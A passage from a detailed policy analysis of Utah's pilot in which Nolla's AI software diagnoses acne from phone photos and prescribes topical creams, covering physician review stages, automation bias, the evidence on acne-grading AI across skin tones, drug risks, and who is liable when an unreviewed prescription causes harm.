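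One hundred patients are far too few to measure the risk of serious harm. By the same 3/*n* rule of thumb as for the refill pilots, if no serious events occur, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% (one in 170) after 500, when stage two ends. It is almost certainly much lower, but the evidence for that is the drugs' long record in ordinary use, which predates the pilot.

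Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical advisor, told KSL that the first hundred patients are "really critically important", but that the company had already tested the software on more than 10,000 cases. A hundred patients can't make up for weak earlier testing. But if that testing was sound, the first stage only has to confirm that the software works as well on real patients, and 100 may be enough to reveal a large drop in performance.

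Stage two will give a much better estimate. An agreement rate of 95% over 500 cases has a confidence interval of about 93% to 97%, and software with a true rate of 90% would pass less than one time in a thousand. But all 500 patients will have received their prescriptions before the state has those results.

### What a 10% sample can catch

In stage three, physicians review a sample mainly to find out how often the software makes mistakes. This review does little to help the patients who receive the wrong prescription.

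Suppose 1 prescription in 100 is wrong, and a physician reviews 100 of the 1,000 prescriptions the software writes in a month. The chance that the sample contains at least one wrong prescription is about 63%. If the physician recognizes only half of the wrong prescriptions, the chance of spotting one is about 39% in a given month and about 78% over three months. The physician would probably notice the problem eventually, but in the meantime about nine wrong prescriptions a month would go unreviewed.

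Reviewing a fixed percentage also works badly when there are few patients. If the software writes only 50 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample is five cases and has about a 5% chance of containing an error. A rule such as "10% or 50 cases, whichever is larger" would fix this with little extra work.

Physicians must also review every case with a side effect or an escalation, and the Office adds any case with a clinical disagreement. These reviews should catch many of the patients whose treatment goes visibly wrong, but they depend on the patient reporting a problem or the software recognizing one. The random sample is the main way to find a patient who has the wrong diagnosis, feels no irritation and is waiting for an ineffective cream to work.

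Nolla could catch more mistakes with the same number of reviews by choosing some of the cases deliberately. Mistakes are probably more common among patients whose severity score is just below the cutoff, whose photographs are poor, or whose skin problem is new. Reviewers could look at more of these cases, but they would still need some chosen at random to estimate the overall error rate.

### Whether physicians notice the software's mistakes

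All these calculations treat the physicians' verdicts as reliable, but people who see a computer's answer first tend to examine the evidence less carefully, which psychologists call automation bias. In Nolla's pilot, a physician who sees "moderate acne, tretinoin" in Maria's file may look for reasons to approve the prescription. The same physician might have thought of rosacea if the file had contained only her photographs.

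Several experiments with doctors have found a large effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%.

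Those figures compare good advice with bad advice. They don't show how the same radiologists would have done with no advice, so some of the gap could come from differences between the images. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), 457 hospital clinicians assessed written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure, some without AI. Their accuracy was 73% without AI, rose by about 3 percentage points with a reasonably good model, and fell by about 11 points with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Showing the clinicians an explanation of the biased model's reasoning didn't significantly reduce that drop.

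*Human–Computer Collaboration for Skin Cancer Recognition* (Tschandl et al., 2020) found that good AI advice made clinicians more accurate, but faulty advice misled even experts. Of the three studies, this one is closest to Nolla's task because the participants judged skin conditions from pictures.

Rare mistakes are also easier to miss. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for a target object in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed about 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did. They weren't physicians, and reading a patient's file is a different task. Still, the finding suggests that reviewers in Nolla's pilot may get worse at catching the remaining mistakes as the software improves.

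None of these experiments tested physicians who approve acne prescriptions, and the numbers may not carry over. Physicians might be more careful than volunteers in an experiment because they have a real patient and a license at stake, or less careful if they have 40 files to clear in a morning. But the experiments found bias in the same direction consistently enough that a 95% agreement rate probably overstates how often the physicians would have reached the same answer by themselves.

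### Whether a second physician solves the problem

Two physicians will catch more wrong prescriptions than one will, as long as they don't both miss the same ones. Suppose the software writes 100 wrong prescriptions, and a physician working without its advice would catch 80 of them. If two such physicians work separately and their mistakes are unrelated, only about 4 of the 100 will get past both.

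Now suppose that physicians who see the software's answer first each catch only 50 of the 100 errors, instead of 80. About 25 errors would then get past both physicians. The second physician would still halve the number missed, but a single physician who hadn't seen the software's answer would miss only 20.

The physicians' mistakes are also probably related, because they see the same photographs and answers. If 20 of the 100 wrong prescriptions involve something the file doesn't show, such as a steroid cream the patient never mentioned, both physicians will miss all 20, and so would a third or fourth.

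Nolla says its two physicians review each prescription "independently", which most naturally means that neither sees the other's verdict. That protects against one physician following the other. But both are reviewing the software's prescription, so neither is independent of the software, and given Fadul's two roles, they don't seem to be independent of the company either.

Stage one would be a much better test if one of the two physicians saw only the photographs and the medical answers, and wrote down a diagnosis, a severity grade and a treatment before looking at what the software chose. The other could review the prescription as planned. If the first physician disagreed with the software far more often than the second, Nolla and the state would know that the planned reviews were too lenient. With only 100 patients, this would take a few extra hours of a physician's time.

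Nolla could also mix in test files with known mistakes and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport security does something similar when it projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. The test files would be particularly useful in stage three, where a month without reported errors could mean the software did well or the reviewer stopped paying attention.

### Whether physicians should review less

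The practical argument for lighter review is that full review uses up most of the time the software is supposed to save. If one review takes three minutes, 1,000 prescriptions would take about 100 hours of physicians' time in stage one, 50 hours in stage two and 5 hours in stage three, plus time for escalations and side effects. The two reviews per prescription in stage one aren't much quicker than a short telehealth visit. If physicians always had to approve every prescription, Nolla would make collecting information convenient but would do little about the shortage of doctors.

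Ordinary medicine doesn't meet the standard of stage one either. When a family doctor prescribes tretinoin, a pharmacist checks the order, but no other doctor examines the photographs or signs off. Requiring two physicians forever would be unreasonable if the software proved as accurate as the family doctor. The pilot hasn't shown that yet, and a doctor who sees the patient in person can also notice things the app's questions don't cover.

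Another argument is that the state can't learn how the software performs alone without letting it work alone. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) calls each mitigation agreement "a controlled test" of one way to deliver a regulated service. A pilot that stayed in stage one would mostly test the software as a doctor's assistant, which is close to what Nolla already sells in other states. This is a fair point, but it supports moving slowly as much as moving at all. Physicians could learn much of the same thing by recording what the software would have done alone while they still approved each prescription.

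The main argument against lighter review is that the state has defended these pilots by pointing to full review, as it did when it refused to suspend Doctronic's. It can't defend Nolla's pilot that way once stage two begins. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also tells patients that where it allows AI to help with a diagnosis, a licensed clinician reviews the work "before it changes anyone's care". This is true of stage one but won't be true of stages two and three, so the Office should correct it before Nolla advances to stage two.

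It would make sense to show members of the Board the results of stage one, including every prescription that either physician rejected, before the state gives its written approval. The Board argued in the Doctronic dispute that it was best placed to judge whether a refill meets the standard of care, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The argument is at least as strong for a first prescription, which requires a diagnosis. Boyd, the Office's director, told KSL that members of the Board had also helped to develop Nolla's pilot.

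The move to stage two seems defensible if stage one goes well. A physician will still review every case within about a week, and using the wrong acne cream for a week rarely does lasting harm. But the review will protect patients only if the physician can quickly tell them to stop using the cream, rather than just record a disagreement for the statistics.

The move to stage three is harder to justify on the current schedule. Stage two may last only eight weeks, which is often too short for the creams to take full effect. Some patients will join near the end of the stage, so the state could approve lighter review before anyone knows whether they got better. A wrong diagnosis often becomes clear only when the treatment fails. If the state waited 12 weeks after the last stage-two patient began treatment, stage three could start no earlier than about 22 March 2027. That would still leave about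 28 weeks of the pilot's first year to test the software with lighter review.

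## Evidence on diagnosing and treating acne from photographs

Licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the treatment recommendations Nolla's software made in real-world cases, according to company statements in ASCO AI in Oncology. Fadul told KSL that the company tested the software on more than 10,000 cases before launch.

Both figures are hard to judge because Nolla seems not to have published a study supporting them. It hasn't said publicly how many cases the 96% is based on, or whether those cases overlap with the 10,000. Nor has it given the patients' skin tones, the severity of their acne, or whether the reviewers were dermatologists, family doctors or nurse practitioners. Nolla says that dermatologists were among the outsiders who reviewed the pilot's design before approval, which is reassuring about the design but doesn't show how often the software is right.

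The cases probably came from Nolla's existing services, in which software drafts treatment plans and clinicians review them. If so, the cases were realistic, but the reviewers had seen the software's answer before forming their own, and many of the patients were Norwegians, most of whom have light skin.

The larger uncertainty about the 96% figure is what the reviewers were agreeing to. Sample size is probably the smallest problem, because the margin of error would be less than half a percentage point if the figure came from all 10,000 cases.

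### Agreement, correct diagnosis and clearer skin

Suppose 1,000 people use the app, of whom 970 have acne and 30 have something that resembles it. The software prescribes a sensible acne cream to all of them. Reviewing clinicians who catch all 30 mistakes would still agree with the software 97% of the time. Software that can't recognize any condition except acne could therefore have a 96% agreement rate.

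If the clinicians also miss some of the 30, the agreement rate goes up. To measure diagnostic accuracy properly, Nolla would need to compare the software's diagnoses with ones that don't depend on the software or on one hurried reviewer, such as those of several dermatologists who examined the patients in person.

A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee clearer skin. In drug trials, many patients still have visible acne after 12 weeks of a good topical treatment, and some improve on a cream with no active drug. People tend to seek help when their acne is at its worst, so some would improve without treatment. To show that its software's prescriptions clear skin as well as doctors' do, Nolla would have to compare its patients with similar patients whom doctors treated without the software.

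### How often dermatologists agree with each other

Dermatologists often grade the same acne differently. Researchers usually measure this with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and close to 0 when their scores barely distinguish one patient from another. Dermatology Times described a review of acne severity measures in which only 33% of the studies comparing different raters reached 0.75. Raters were more consistent with themselves, and 71% of the studies testing this reached 0.80.

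Choosing a treatment leaves even more room for disagreement. For what appears to be the mildest group of patients, the treatment guide from Rady Children's (2026), a pediatric hospital in San Diego, lists four options: benzoyl peroxide, a retinoid, azelaic acid, or a combination of topical drugs. Two dermatologists picking from these at random would match 25% of the time. Real dermatologists would match more often because they have reasons and habits, but a 96% match rate is hard to believe.

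Nolla's clinicians therefore almost certainly used the more lenient definition of agreement, which only requires the software's choice to be acceptable. The 96% shouldn't be read as evidence that the software would make the same choices as a dermatologist.

Approval from a family doctor is weaker evidence of a correct diagnosis than approval from a dermatologist. *Development and assessment of an artificial intelligence-based tool for skin condition diagnosis* tested 20 primary care physicians and 20 nurse practitioners on photographs and medical histories from patients with a wide range of skin problems. Without AI, the physicians agreed with a panel of three dermatologists 48% of the time and the nurse practitioners 46%. With AI, both rates rose to 58%. Acne is easier to recognize than many of those conditions, so the gap between family doctors and dermatologists is probably much smaller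 for Nolla's patients.

### Independent tests of acne software

The best overview is *Artificial Intelligence in the Assessment and Grading of Acne Vulgaris*, a systematic review by Traini, Palmisano and colleagues (2025). It found 29 studies that compared acne software with dermatologists' assessments. All were retrospective, meaning that researchers ran the software on existing photographs and didn't follow new patients to see whether its answers led to good care.

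Only one of the 29 studies examined whether software could distinguish acne from no acne. Sixteen dealt with severity and 12 with finding or counting individual spots. This is partly because the review included only studies of patients with diagnosed acne. The studies therefore offer little evidence on whether software can recognize acne, which Nolla's AI needs to do before writing a first prescription.

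Reported accuracy ranged from about 20% to 86% in the review's main text, but the figure in its summary is 97.6% in controlled settings. These numbers aren't really comparable, because the lowest came from software that locates individual spots, which is harder than grading the whole face.

Studies also grade acne on different scales. On the Hayashi scale, acne is severe if one side of the face has 21 to 50 inflamed spots. A patient with 22 small pustules and no nodules would have severe acne on that scale but might well have moderate acne on the Investigator Global Assessment. Good results on one scale therefore don't show that Nolla's cutoff of 3.5 is appropriate.

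Many of the studies also tested software on the same photographs. Sixteen used public collections, mainly ACNE04, which has 1,457 photographs. Software can get better at assessing those photographs without getting better at assessing new ones. Only seven studies used photographs that patients took on their own phones, as Nolla's patients do.

*Deep Learning-Based Acne Severity Classification Using Standardized Facial Images of Japanese Patients* (Watanabe, Iinuma and colleagues, 2025) describes software trained on clinic photographs with fixed lighting, distance and poses. Under these favorable conditions, it correctly graded severity, on a scale of 0 to 4, in 54 of 60 test images. Most errors were off by one grade, and it never confused clear skin with severe acne.

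According to the paper's text, the software correctly identified all 30 images in the top two grades. A table in the paper gives a lower figure for grade 3, but that figure is impossible with 14 images, and the figures in the text fit the overall score. This result is encouraging for Nolla's plan to screen out severe acne, but by the 3/*n* rule, such software could still miss up to about 10% of these cases.

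The software did worse on grades 1 and 2, getting 15 of 20 right. For Nolla, confusing almost clear skin with mild acne would matter little, because both patients might get the same cream. It matters much more to distinguish moderate from severe acne, since that distinction determines which patients see a doctor.

These results are also probably better than the software would achieve on new patients. The researchers seem to have used the 60 test images to decide when to stop training, and they don't mention keeping all of a patient's photographs together in either the training set or the test set. If the software trained on the left side of someone's face and was then tested on the right side, the test was easier than grading someone it hadn't trained on.

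None of this establishes whether acne software is better than a dermatologist, because most studies treat dermatologists' grades as correct and count any disagreement as the software's mistake. *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence-powered acne grading system* used an unusually careful version of this method. Seven experienced dermatologists graded 40 patients, and the three who agreed best with their colleagues then graded the other 1,461 sets of photographs. The researchers used the median of their three grades as the correct one. This makes the reference grades more consistent, but it also removes some of the disagreement between dermatologists that a patient would meet in ordinary practice.

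### Remote and in-person acne care

The evidence that doctors can manage acne from photographs is better than the evidence that software can. Science 37, a company that runs clinical trials remotely, compared a dermatologist's in-person assessments of 60 people with assessments from iPhone photographs. Dermatology Times reported that the coefficients comparing the two were 0.72 for inflamed spots, 0.72 for blackheads and whiteheads, and 0.82 for cysts. The assessments were about as consistent as dermatologists usually are. The cyst result is particularly useful because Nolla has to exclude patients with cyst-like acne.

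Patients also seem to do about as well with online visits as with office visits. *A Randomized Trial to Evaluate the Efficacy of Online Follow-up Visits in the Management of Acne* (Watson et al., 2010) assigned 151 people with mild to moderate acne to office visits or to online visits, for which they sent photographs. Among the 121 who finished, the number of inflamed spots fell by an average of about 9 in the office group and 7 in the online group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

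The trial is old, but its patients and method resemble Nolla's. It tested only follow-up visits, after a doctor had diagnosed the patients, so it supports the weekly check-ins more than the first prescription. A dermatologist, rather than software, read the photographs.

### Skin tone and image quality

Inflamed acne is usually red or pink on light skin. On dark skin it may look brown or purple, or nearly match the skin around it. Acne also leaves flat marks after a spot has healed. Red marks are more noticeable on light skin, while dark marks are more common and last longer on brown and black skin. Watanabe and colleagues warn that software can mistake both kinds of mark for active acne.

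The errors can therefore go in either direction. Software that relies on redness may grade a dark-skinned patient's acne too low and miss severe cases. If it counts old dark marks as new spots, it will grade the acne too high and perhaps choose a stronger cream than necessary. That cream may irritate the skin, which can leave new dark marks on dark skin.

Of the 16 acne software studies for which Traini and colleagues could find the patients' ethnicity, 15 mainly involved East Asian patients. The other used 5,972 phone photographs from 1,072 patients in several countries, including France, South Africa, China and India. Watanabe and colleagues say that most acne software learned from Caucasian patients, but the count by Traini and colleagues is more convincing. It suggests that the published research has tested acne software too little on Black patients and on white patients, who make up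 most of Utah's population.

Doctors are also less accurate at diagnosing skin disease on dark skin. In *Deep Learning-Aided Decision Support for Diagnosis of Skin Disease Across Skin Tones*, Groh and colleagues (2024) asked 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians to diagnose photographs of various skin diseases. The difference in accuracy was about 4 percentage points in both groups. AI advice made both groups more accurate overall, but it widened the gap between skin tones for the primary care physicians. So a physician's approval may be least reliable for the same patients on whom Nolla's software is most likely to fail.

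An overall score can hide poor performance on dark skin. If 5% of Nolla's test patients had dark skin and clinicians agreed with the software in only 60% of their cases, 98% agreement for everyone else would still give an overall rate of 96%. The pilot's first stage will provide little evidence about this either. Fewer than 2% of Utah residents are Black, so if the first 100 patients resemble the state's population, only one or two will be Black. Nolla could recruit more dark-skinned patients, or test the software on photographs from elsewhere, and report the results separately for each skin tone.

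Poor photographs make all of this harder, and published studies contain little information about them. Traini and colleagues found that 17 of the 29 studies didn't give details of the image resolution or of the pictures used to check the software. Even with good clinic photographs, Watanabe and colleagues' face-detection program processed only 298 of 368, perhaps because side views are difficult. The paper reports a 98% success rate, but 298 of 368 is 81%. Nolla's app needs a reliable way to reject a bad scan and ask for another, especially since it also relies on side views.

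### Conditions that resemble acne

Several other conditions cause bumps on the face. The table gives rough judgments of how often software might mistake them for mild or moderate acne, because good figures for people who use acne apps don't seem to exist.

| Condition | Clues that it isn't ordinary acne | Chance of a mistake | Likely effect of the pilot's creams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosacea | Flushing, lasting redness in the middle of the face, no blackheads | Fairly high in adults over 30 | Tretinoin may sting and worsen redness; azelaic acid may help |
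| Perioral dermatitis | Small bumps around the mouth, nose or eyes, often after using a steroid cream | Moderate, mainly in women | Retinoids may irritate it for weeks |
| Fungal folliculitis | Itchy bumps of the same size, often on the forehead, chest and back | Low to moderate | Clindamycin won't help and may make it worse |
| Drug-induced acne | Sudden, similar-looking bumps after starting a medicine | Low | May help a little, but the cause remains |
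| Hormonal disorder | Irregular periods, extra facial hair, acne along the jaw | High, if the software judges only the face | May improve the skin while the disorder goes untreated |

With the first three conditions, the usual harm is a sore face and a delay of weeks or months before the right treatment, and permanent damage is rare. Fungal folliculitis may be harder for Nolla to spot than for a doctor, because the app scans only the face and the bumps that best identify it may be on the patient's back.

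Drug-induced acne can be more important because of the drug causing it. Steroids, testosterone, lithium and some epilepsy and cancer drugs can produce acne-like bumps. The acne cream is unlikely to be dangerous, but a patient who reacts badly to a cancer drug should talk to the doctor who prescribed that drug. Checking patients' medicines against a good list in the questionnaire would identify many of these cases.

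Hormonal disorders are the most serious of the five. The most common is polycystic ovary syndrome, which affects roughly one in ten women of reproductive age, many of whom don't know they have it. It raises the risk of diabetes and can make it harder to get pregnant. A woman with the syndrome may have acne, so the software's diagnosis would be correct, the cream would be reasonable, and a reviewer could rightly agree with both. But she would have missed a chance to find out she has the syndrome.

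Dermatologists also miss hormonal causes of acne, particularly in short appointments. Most women with acne don't need hormone tests, but asking about irregular periods and unusual hair growth takes less than a minute. If Nolla's questionnaire includes both questions and the software escalates the relevant answers, the app could be more consistent than a busy doctor.

Rarer mistakes could be worse, such as treating skin cancer as acne. Basal cell carcinoma, a common and usually slow-growing skin cancer, can look like a pimple that won't heal. It is unlikely in a 24-year-old like Maria but less so in a 60-year-old. Sending every patient above a certain age to a doctor would reduce this risk and affect few people, since most acne patients are young.

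Nolla could test the software on these conditions without exposing anyone to the wrong drug. It could mix scans of ordinary acne with scans from 100 people with rosacea, perioral dermatitis or another condition confirmed by dermatologists, then count how many of the 100 the software would prescribe acne drugs for. Nolla would learn more about the software's diagnostic accuracy from this test than from another 10,000 ordinary cases. If the software made the mistake for ten of the 100, its true error rate for people with these conditions would probably be between 5% and 18%.

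### Known harms of the drugs

Irritation is by far the most common side effect. Rady Children's tells clinicians to expect redness and drying and advises patients to use a moisturizing sunscreen. Adapalene works as well as tretinoin and irritates less, according to Merck Manuals' *Medications Used to Treat Acne*. Adapalene is also available without a prescription, so the best advice for some patients may be to buy it at a pharmacy.

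Retinoids are the main concern in pregnancy. Studies of women who used a retinoid cream early in pregnancy haven't shown a clear increase in birth defects, but they are too small to rule out a modest risk, so doctors generally avoid the creams. The Government of British Columbia's *Acne topicals* (2026) also advises against retinoids for anyone planning a pregnancy. Utah's published exclusions mention patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding, but not those who are trying to conceive. The app should also ask whether a patient is trying to conceive, because a woman may use a cream for several weeks before she knows she is pregnant.

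Resistance to an antibiotic cream can harm people who never used it. When someone uses clindamycin alone for months, the bacteria it can't kill survive and can spread to other people. Resistance develops frequently with erythromycin, another topical antibiotic, according to Merck Manuals. Benzoyl peroxide also kills bacteria, but they don't easily become resistant to it. DermCollective recommends using it both alongside an antibiotic and after a course of one.

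The pilot's formulary includes clindamycin, which the protocol should allow only with benzoyl peroxide. A combined product is safest. If the app tells patients to buy benzoyl peroxide separately, some won't, perhaps because it dries the skin and bleaches towels. Patients who use only clindamycin may see good results at first, so neither the agreement rate nor a count of side effects would reveal the problem.

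A smaller risk is that azelaic acid may lighten the skin. Patients may welcome this on the dark marks that acne leaves, but less so on the skin around them.

### How the treatments compare with current guidelines

The three drugs Utah has named are all standard. The American Academy of Dermatology's 2024 acne guidelines strongly recommend topical retinoids such as tretinoin, benzoyl peroxide, and topical antibiotics such as clindamycin, though not antibiotics alone. They conditionally recommend azelaic acid. They also encourage combining drugs that work in different ways, so software that usually prescribed a single cream would fall short of good practice for many patients.

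For mild acne, a dermatologist would probably have little to add to the pilot's list of drugs. The list covers moderate acne less well. Rady Children's guide, which is for children and teenagers, appears to start moderate cases on combinations of topical drugs, either alone or with an oral antibiotic or hormonal treatment. Adult care follows a similar pattern. Nolla's software can offer only the topical drugs, so patients with moderate acne who need pills depend on quick escalation.

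When a treatment fails, clinicians following the same guide first check whether the patient has been using it, then add or change topical drugs. Nolla's weekly check-ins are well suited to the first step and could prevent the mistake, common in ordinary care, of replacing a good cream that the patient hardly used.

### Whether acne is a low-risk place to start

ABC News quoted Nolla as saying it chose acne because it is "well understood, low risk, and backed by decades of clinical evidence". This is largely right about the drugs. Doctors have prescribed most of them for decades, serious harm is very rare, and a patient can usually undo a mistake by stopping the cream. A wrong choice matters less than it would with almost any other common prescription.

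Dermatologists evaluate only 28% of reported skin conditions, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Many of Nolla's patients would otherwise see a family doctor, buy something at a pharmacy or do nothing. For an adult with ordinary mild acne and no easy access to a doctor, using the app is probably better than waiting.

Decades of evidence show that tretinoin treats acne, but clinicians had already diagnosed the patients in those studies, so the evidence doesn't show whether a phone app can tell who has acne. "Low risk" also describes the creams better than the disease. Acne can leave permanent scars, and a cream that seems to be working can delay the diagnosis of a hormonal disorder by months or years.

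Acne is still a sensible place to start, more so than birth control or infections. But if Nolla later asks to prescribe birth control, a clean safety record with such mild drugs should count for very little.

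## Whose prescription it is and who answers for harm

Every prescription in a pilot such as Nolla's goes out under the license and National Provider Identifier of a human physician, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The identifier is a ten-digit number that pharmacies and insurers use to tell which clinician is responsible for an order. That physician is the prescriber of record, even in the later stages, when no physician sees the case before the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Headlines about the pilot tend to leave the physician out. In *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (Vohnoutka, 2026), for example, the line below the headline describes an app that diagnoses acne and sends prescriptions straight to pharmacies.

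In practice, the software makes each decision in those stages. In its legal explanation of the refill pilots, the Office says a physician approves every order, either directly or "through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". On this view, the software carries out a doctor's standing instructions.

Some medical care already works this way. A nurse can give flu shots under a standing order signed by a doctor who never meets the patients. But the nurse is licensed, may notice something the order doesn't cover, and, unlike software, can be sued for a mistake. Diagnosing a rash also takes more judgment than deciding whether an adult is due for a flu shot.

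The documents for Doctronic's refill pilot show how unsettled the description is. The agreement lets the company use its AI to "authorize the renewal" of a prescription, while Doctronic's *Terms of Service* calls the same service "physician-authorized". If a physician authorizes the order, malpractice law has an obvious person to apply to. If the software does, a court has to work out who stands in the prescriber's place. (Whether federal law lets software prescribe at all is a separate question.)

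### What Nolla owes its patients

Nolla's agreement makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring, operating and maintaining the service, so it would be hard for Nolla to blame the state for approving a weak protocol. But Nolla made this promise to the state, so a patient may not be able to sue for a breach of it. A patient's lawyer could still use a breach as evidence that the company was careless.

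The agreement also bars Nolla from using its user terms to "disclaim, limit, restrict, or exclude" its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. This is stricter than the description in the Office's FAQ, which calls it a ban on "broadly" disclaiming liability. Software companies often cap damages at what the customer paid, which for a year of Nolla Derm would be about $60. The clause rules out that cap for harm from a prescription.

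It covers only harm from the AI's outputs, so it probably doesn't cover a leak of patients' photographs. It also doesn't mention arbitration. A term that sent disputes to a private arbitrator would leave Nolla formally liable but deprive patients of a jury, and lawyers could argue about whether that "restricts" liability.

Before enrolling anyone, a company must either self-insure or carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers clinical risks from AI, according to the Office. Without explicit coverage, an insurer might refuse a claim by arguing that no clinician made the decision. Stanford Law School noted that Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy.

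Self-insurance, which means paying claims with the company's own money, is much weaker protection when the company is a startup. A large judgment could use up a good part of Nolla's $4.5 million in seed funding, and a bankrupt company may pay patients very little. The Office's FAQ gives no minimum amount for either option.

The FAQ also says that patients keep all their usual civil, criminal and malpractice remedies. The agreement is worded more narrowly: it preserves the remedies of people who are "physically harmed" and makes an exception for matters "related to the relief granted". The corresponding clauses in Doctronic's agreement refer simply to people who are harmed and contain no such exception.

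The narrower wording probably makes little difference, because the clause preserves remedies rather than removing them, and another clause keeps in force every law that the agreement doesn't expressly waive. But Nolla's lawyers could argue that the parties narrowed it on purpose, so the Office would do better to restore the older wording.

Patients can also complain without suing. The Office takes general concerns about a pilot, the Division takes complaints about a licensed practitioner, and the state's Division of Consumer Protection takes complaints about deceptive business practices.

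### What the Division agrees not to enforce

Under the agreement, patients, third parties and every part of the state government except the Division keep their remedies. The Division gives up enforcement to the extent set out in Schedule A. In Doctronic's schedule, for example, the Division agrees not to pursue the company for unlicensed practice, or under the telehealth rules if the software meets an adjusted version of them. Both promises hold only if Doctronic keeps to its terms.

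The Division also agrees not to discipline a clinician "solely" for being the named prescriber of an AI renewal, as long as the clinician had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. This covers unprofessional conduct as well as unlawful conduct. (The schedule places the physicians' conduct rules in Title 59, Utah's tax code, but the attached link leads to the right section of Title 58.)

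This seems hard to reconcile with the Office's statement that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". The standards still exist, but the agency that enforces them has promised not to use them against a doctor whose only part in a renewal was to allow the use of their name.

Nolla's own Schedule A governs its physicians. A similar promise would make sense there, because few doctors would risk their licenses on prescriptions they never see. But a doctor protected from discipline by the Division could still have to defend a malpractice claim.

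### A patient harmed by an unreviewed prescription

Elena, a hypothetical 35-year-old with brown skin, joins in stage three. She has perioral dermatitis, but the software misdiagnoses it as moderate acne and prescribes tretinoin, a retinoid. No physician reviews the case. Her skin burns and peels for five weeks before she messages a doctor, who tells her to stop using it. The inflammation leaves dark marks that last more than a year, and she spends $900 on a dermatologist.

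Her best claim is probably that Nolla was negligent. A wrong diagnosis doesn't prove this by itself, since careful doctors make mistakes too. She would have a good case if Nolla had never tested the software on perioral dermatitis, or if physicians had found the same mistake in earlier samples and the company had done nothing.

A product liability claim would focus on the software rather than Nolla's conduct, and Elena would have to show that the software was defective. Courts have often treated software as a service or as information rather than a product, but that may be changing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app go forward, though the ruling came early in the case and doesn't bind Utah's courts. Elena would also need a workable definition of a defect, because software that misdiagnoses 2% of patients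 might still be more accurate than most family doctors.

Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence, so if a physician employed by Nolla supervised the software badly, Elena could hold the company responsible for that as well. But the rule applies only if an employee was negligent, so it wouldn't help her if everyone followed a reasonable protocol and the software still made a mistake. Michelle Mello of Stanford said that the doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible, and that courts haven't settled whether the AI company shares that responsibility, mostly because no one has brought them the question.

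Elena could also sue the physician of record for malpractice. The physician might reply that they never had a doctor–patient relationship. Elena would answer that she could not have got the drug without the physician's license.

If the court accepted that there was a relationship, it would have to choose a standard of care. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* (2026), a medical review, cites a legal analysis which found that courts still hold clinicians to the existing standard, and that relying on AI gives them only limited protection. Elena's physician would fail that standard if it were applied literally, since no competent doctor diagnoses a patient without looking at any information about her. A court might instead ask whether the physician helped to write a sensible protocol and supervised it properly. The physician could easily win under that test, so the choice of standard could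 matter more than any of the medical evidence.

Jurors may be more lenient toward doctors who follow an AI's advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) cites US experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting an AI's recommendation. This helps Elena's physician only a little, because the physician never saw the recommendation and so neither followed nor rejected it.

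The finding may matter more in stage one. If reviewing physicians believe a jury would punish them for overruling the software, they have a legal reason to approve doubtful prescriptions, and the agreement rate will rise without the software improving.

A claim against the maker of the tretinoin would have to overcome the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a drug company usually meets its duty to warn by warning the prescriber. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) argues that the doctrine works differently when AI assists a clinician than when it advises patients directly. Elena's case falls between the two, because a physician's name is on the prescription but no physician weighed the manufacturer's warnings for her.

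Etkin and Joralemon also argue that malpractice law may require clinicians to ask patients whether AI has given them prescribing advice. If Elena's family doctor had prescribed a second irritating cream without asking what she was already using, that doctor might share the blame.

The pharmacy is the least likely of these defendants to lose. Tretinoin for a 35-year-old is an ordinary prescription, and nothing on it would suggest dermatitis. In *Schaerrer v. Stewart's Plaza Pharmacy* (2003), Utah's Supreme Court declined to require pharmacists to warn patients about the general risks of prescription drugs, partly because patients get these drugs through a physician. A lawyer could argue that this reasoning is weaker when the physician never saw the case. Elena would have a better claim if the pharmacy had supplied the wrong strength or ignored a conflict with another drug in its records.

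### Proving what caused the harm

Elena must show that the mistake probably caused her injury, and how hard this is depends on which mistake she alleges. If she says the software should have recognized dermatitis, causation is fairly simple to show, because with a correct diagnosis she would not have been prescribed tretinoin and probably would not have been injured.

If a patient claims that a physician should have reviewed her prescription first, she must show that the review would have changed the outcome. Suppose she had dermatitis, and only four in ten physicians would have spotted it from her photographs. Then a review probably wouldn't have helped her, and this claim fails even if skipping the review was careless.

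Elena would have a much harder time proving that the cream caused the harm if she had been in early pregnancy and her baby had been born with a heart defect. Studies haven't shown a clear increase in birth defects from topical retinoids, and some babies have heart defects anyway.

She would also need Nolla's records, including her original images, her answers and the version of the software that assessed her. If the company had not kept that version, nobody could rerun her case to see what went wrong.

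Even a good claim may not be worth bringing. Elena has lost $900 and has marks that will probably fade. Expert witnesses in a malpractice case can easily cost more than she would recover, so many lawyers would turn her down. Most injuries from acne creams will be no worse than hers. For these patients, a quick refund and free treatment from a dermatologist would be worth more than the right to sue, and the state could require Nolla to offer both.

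### The pharmacist's position

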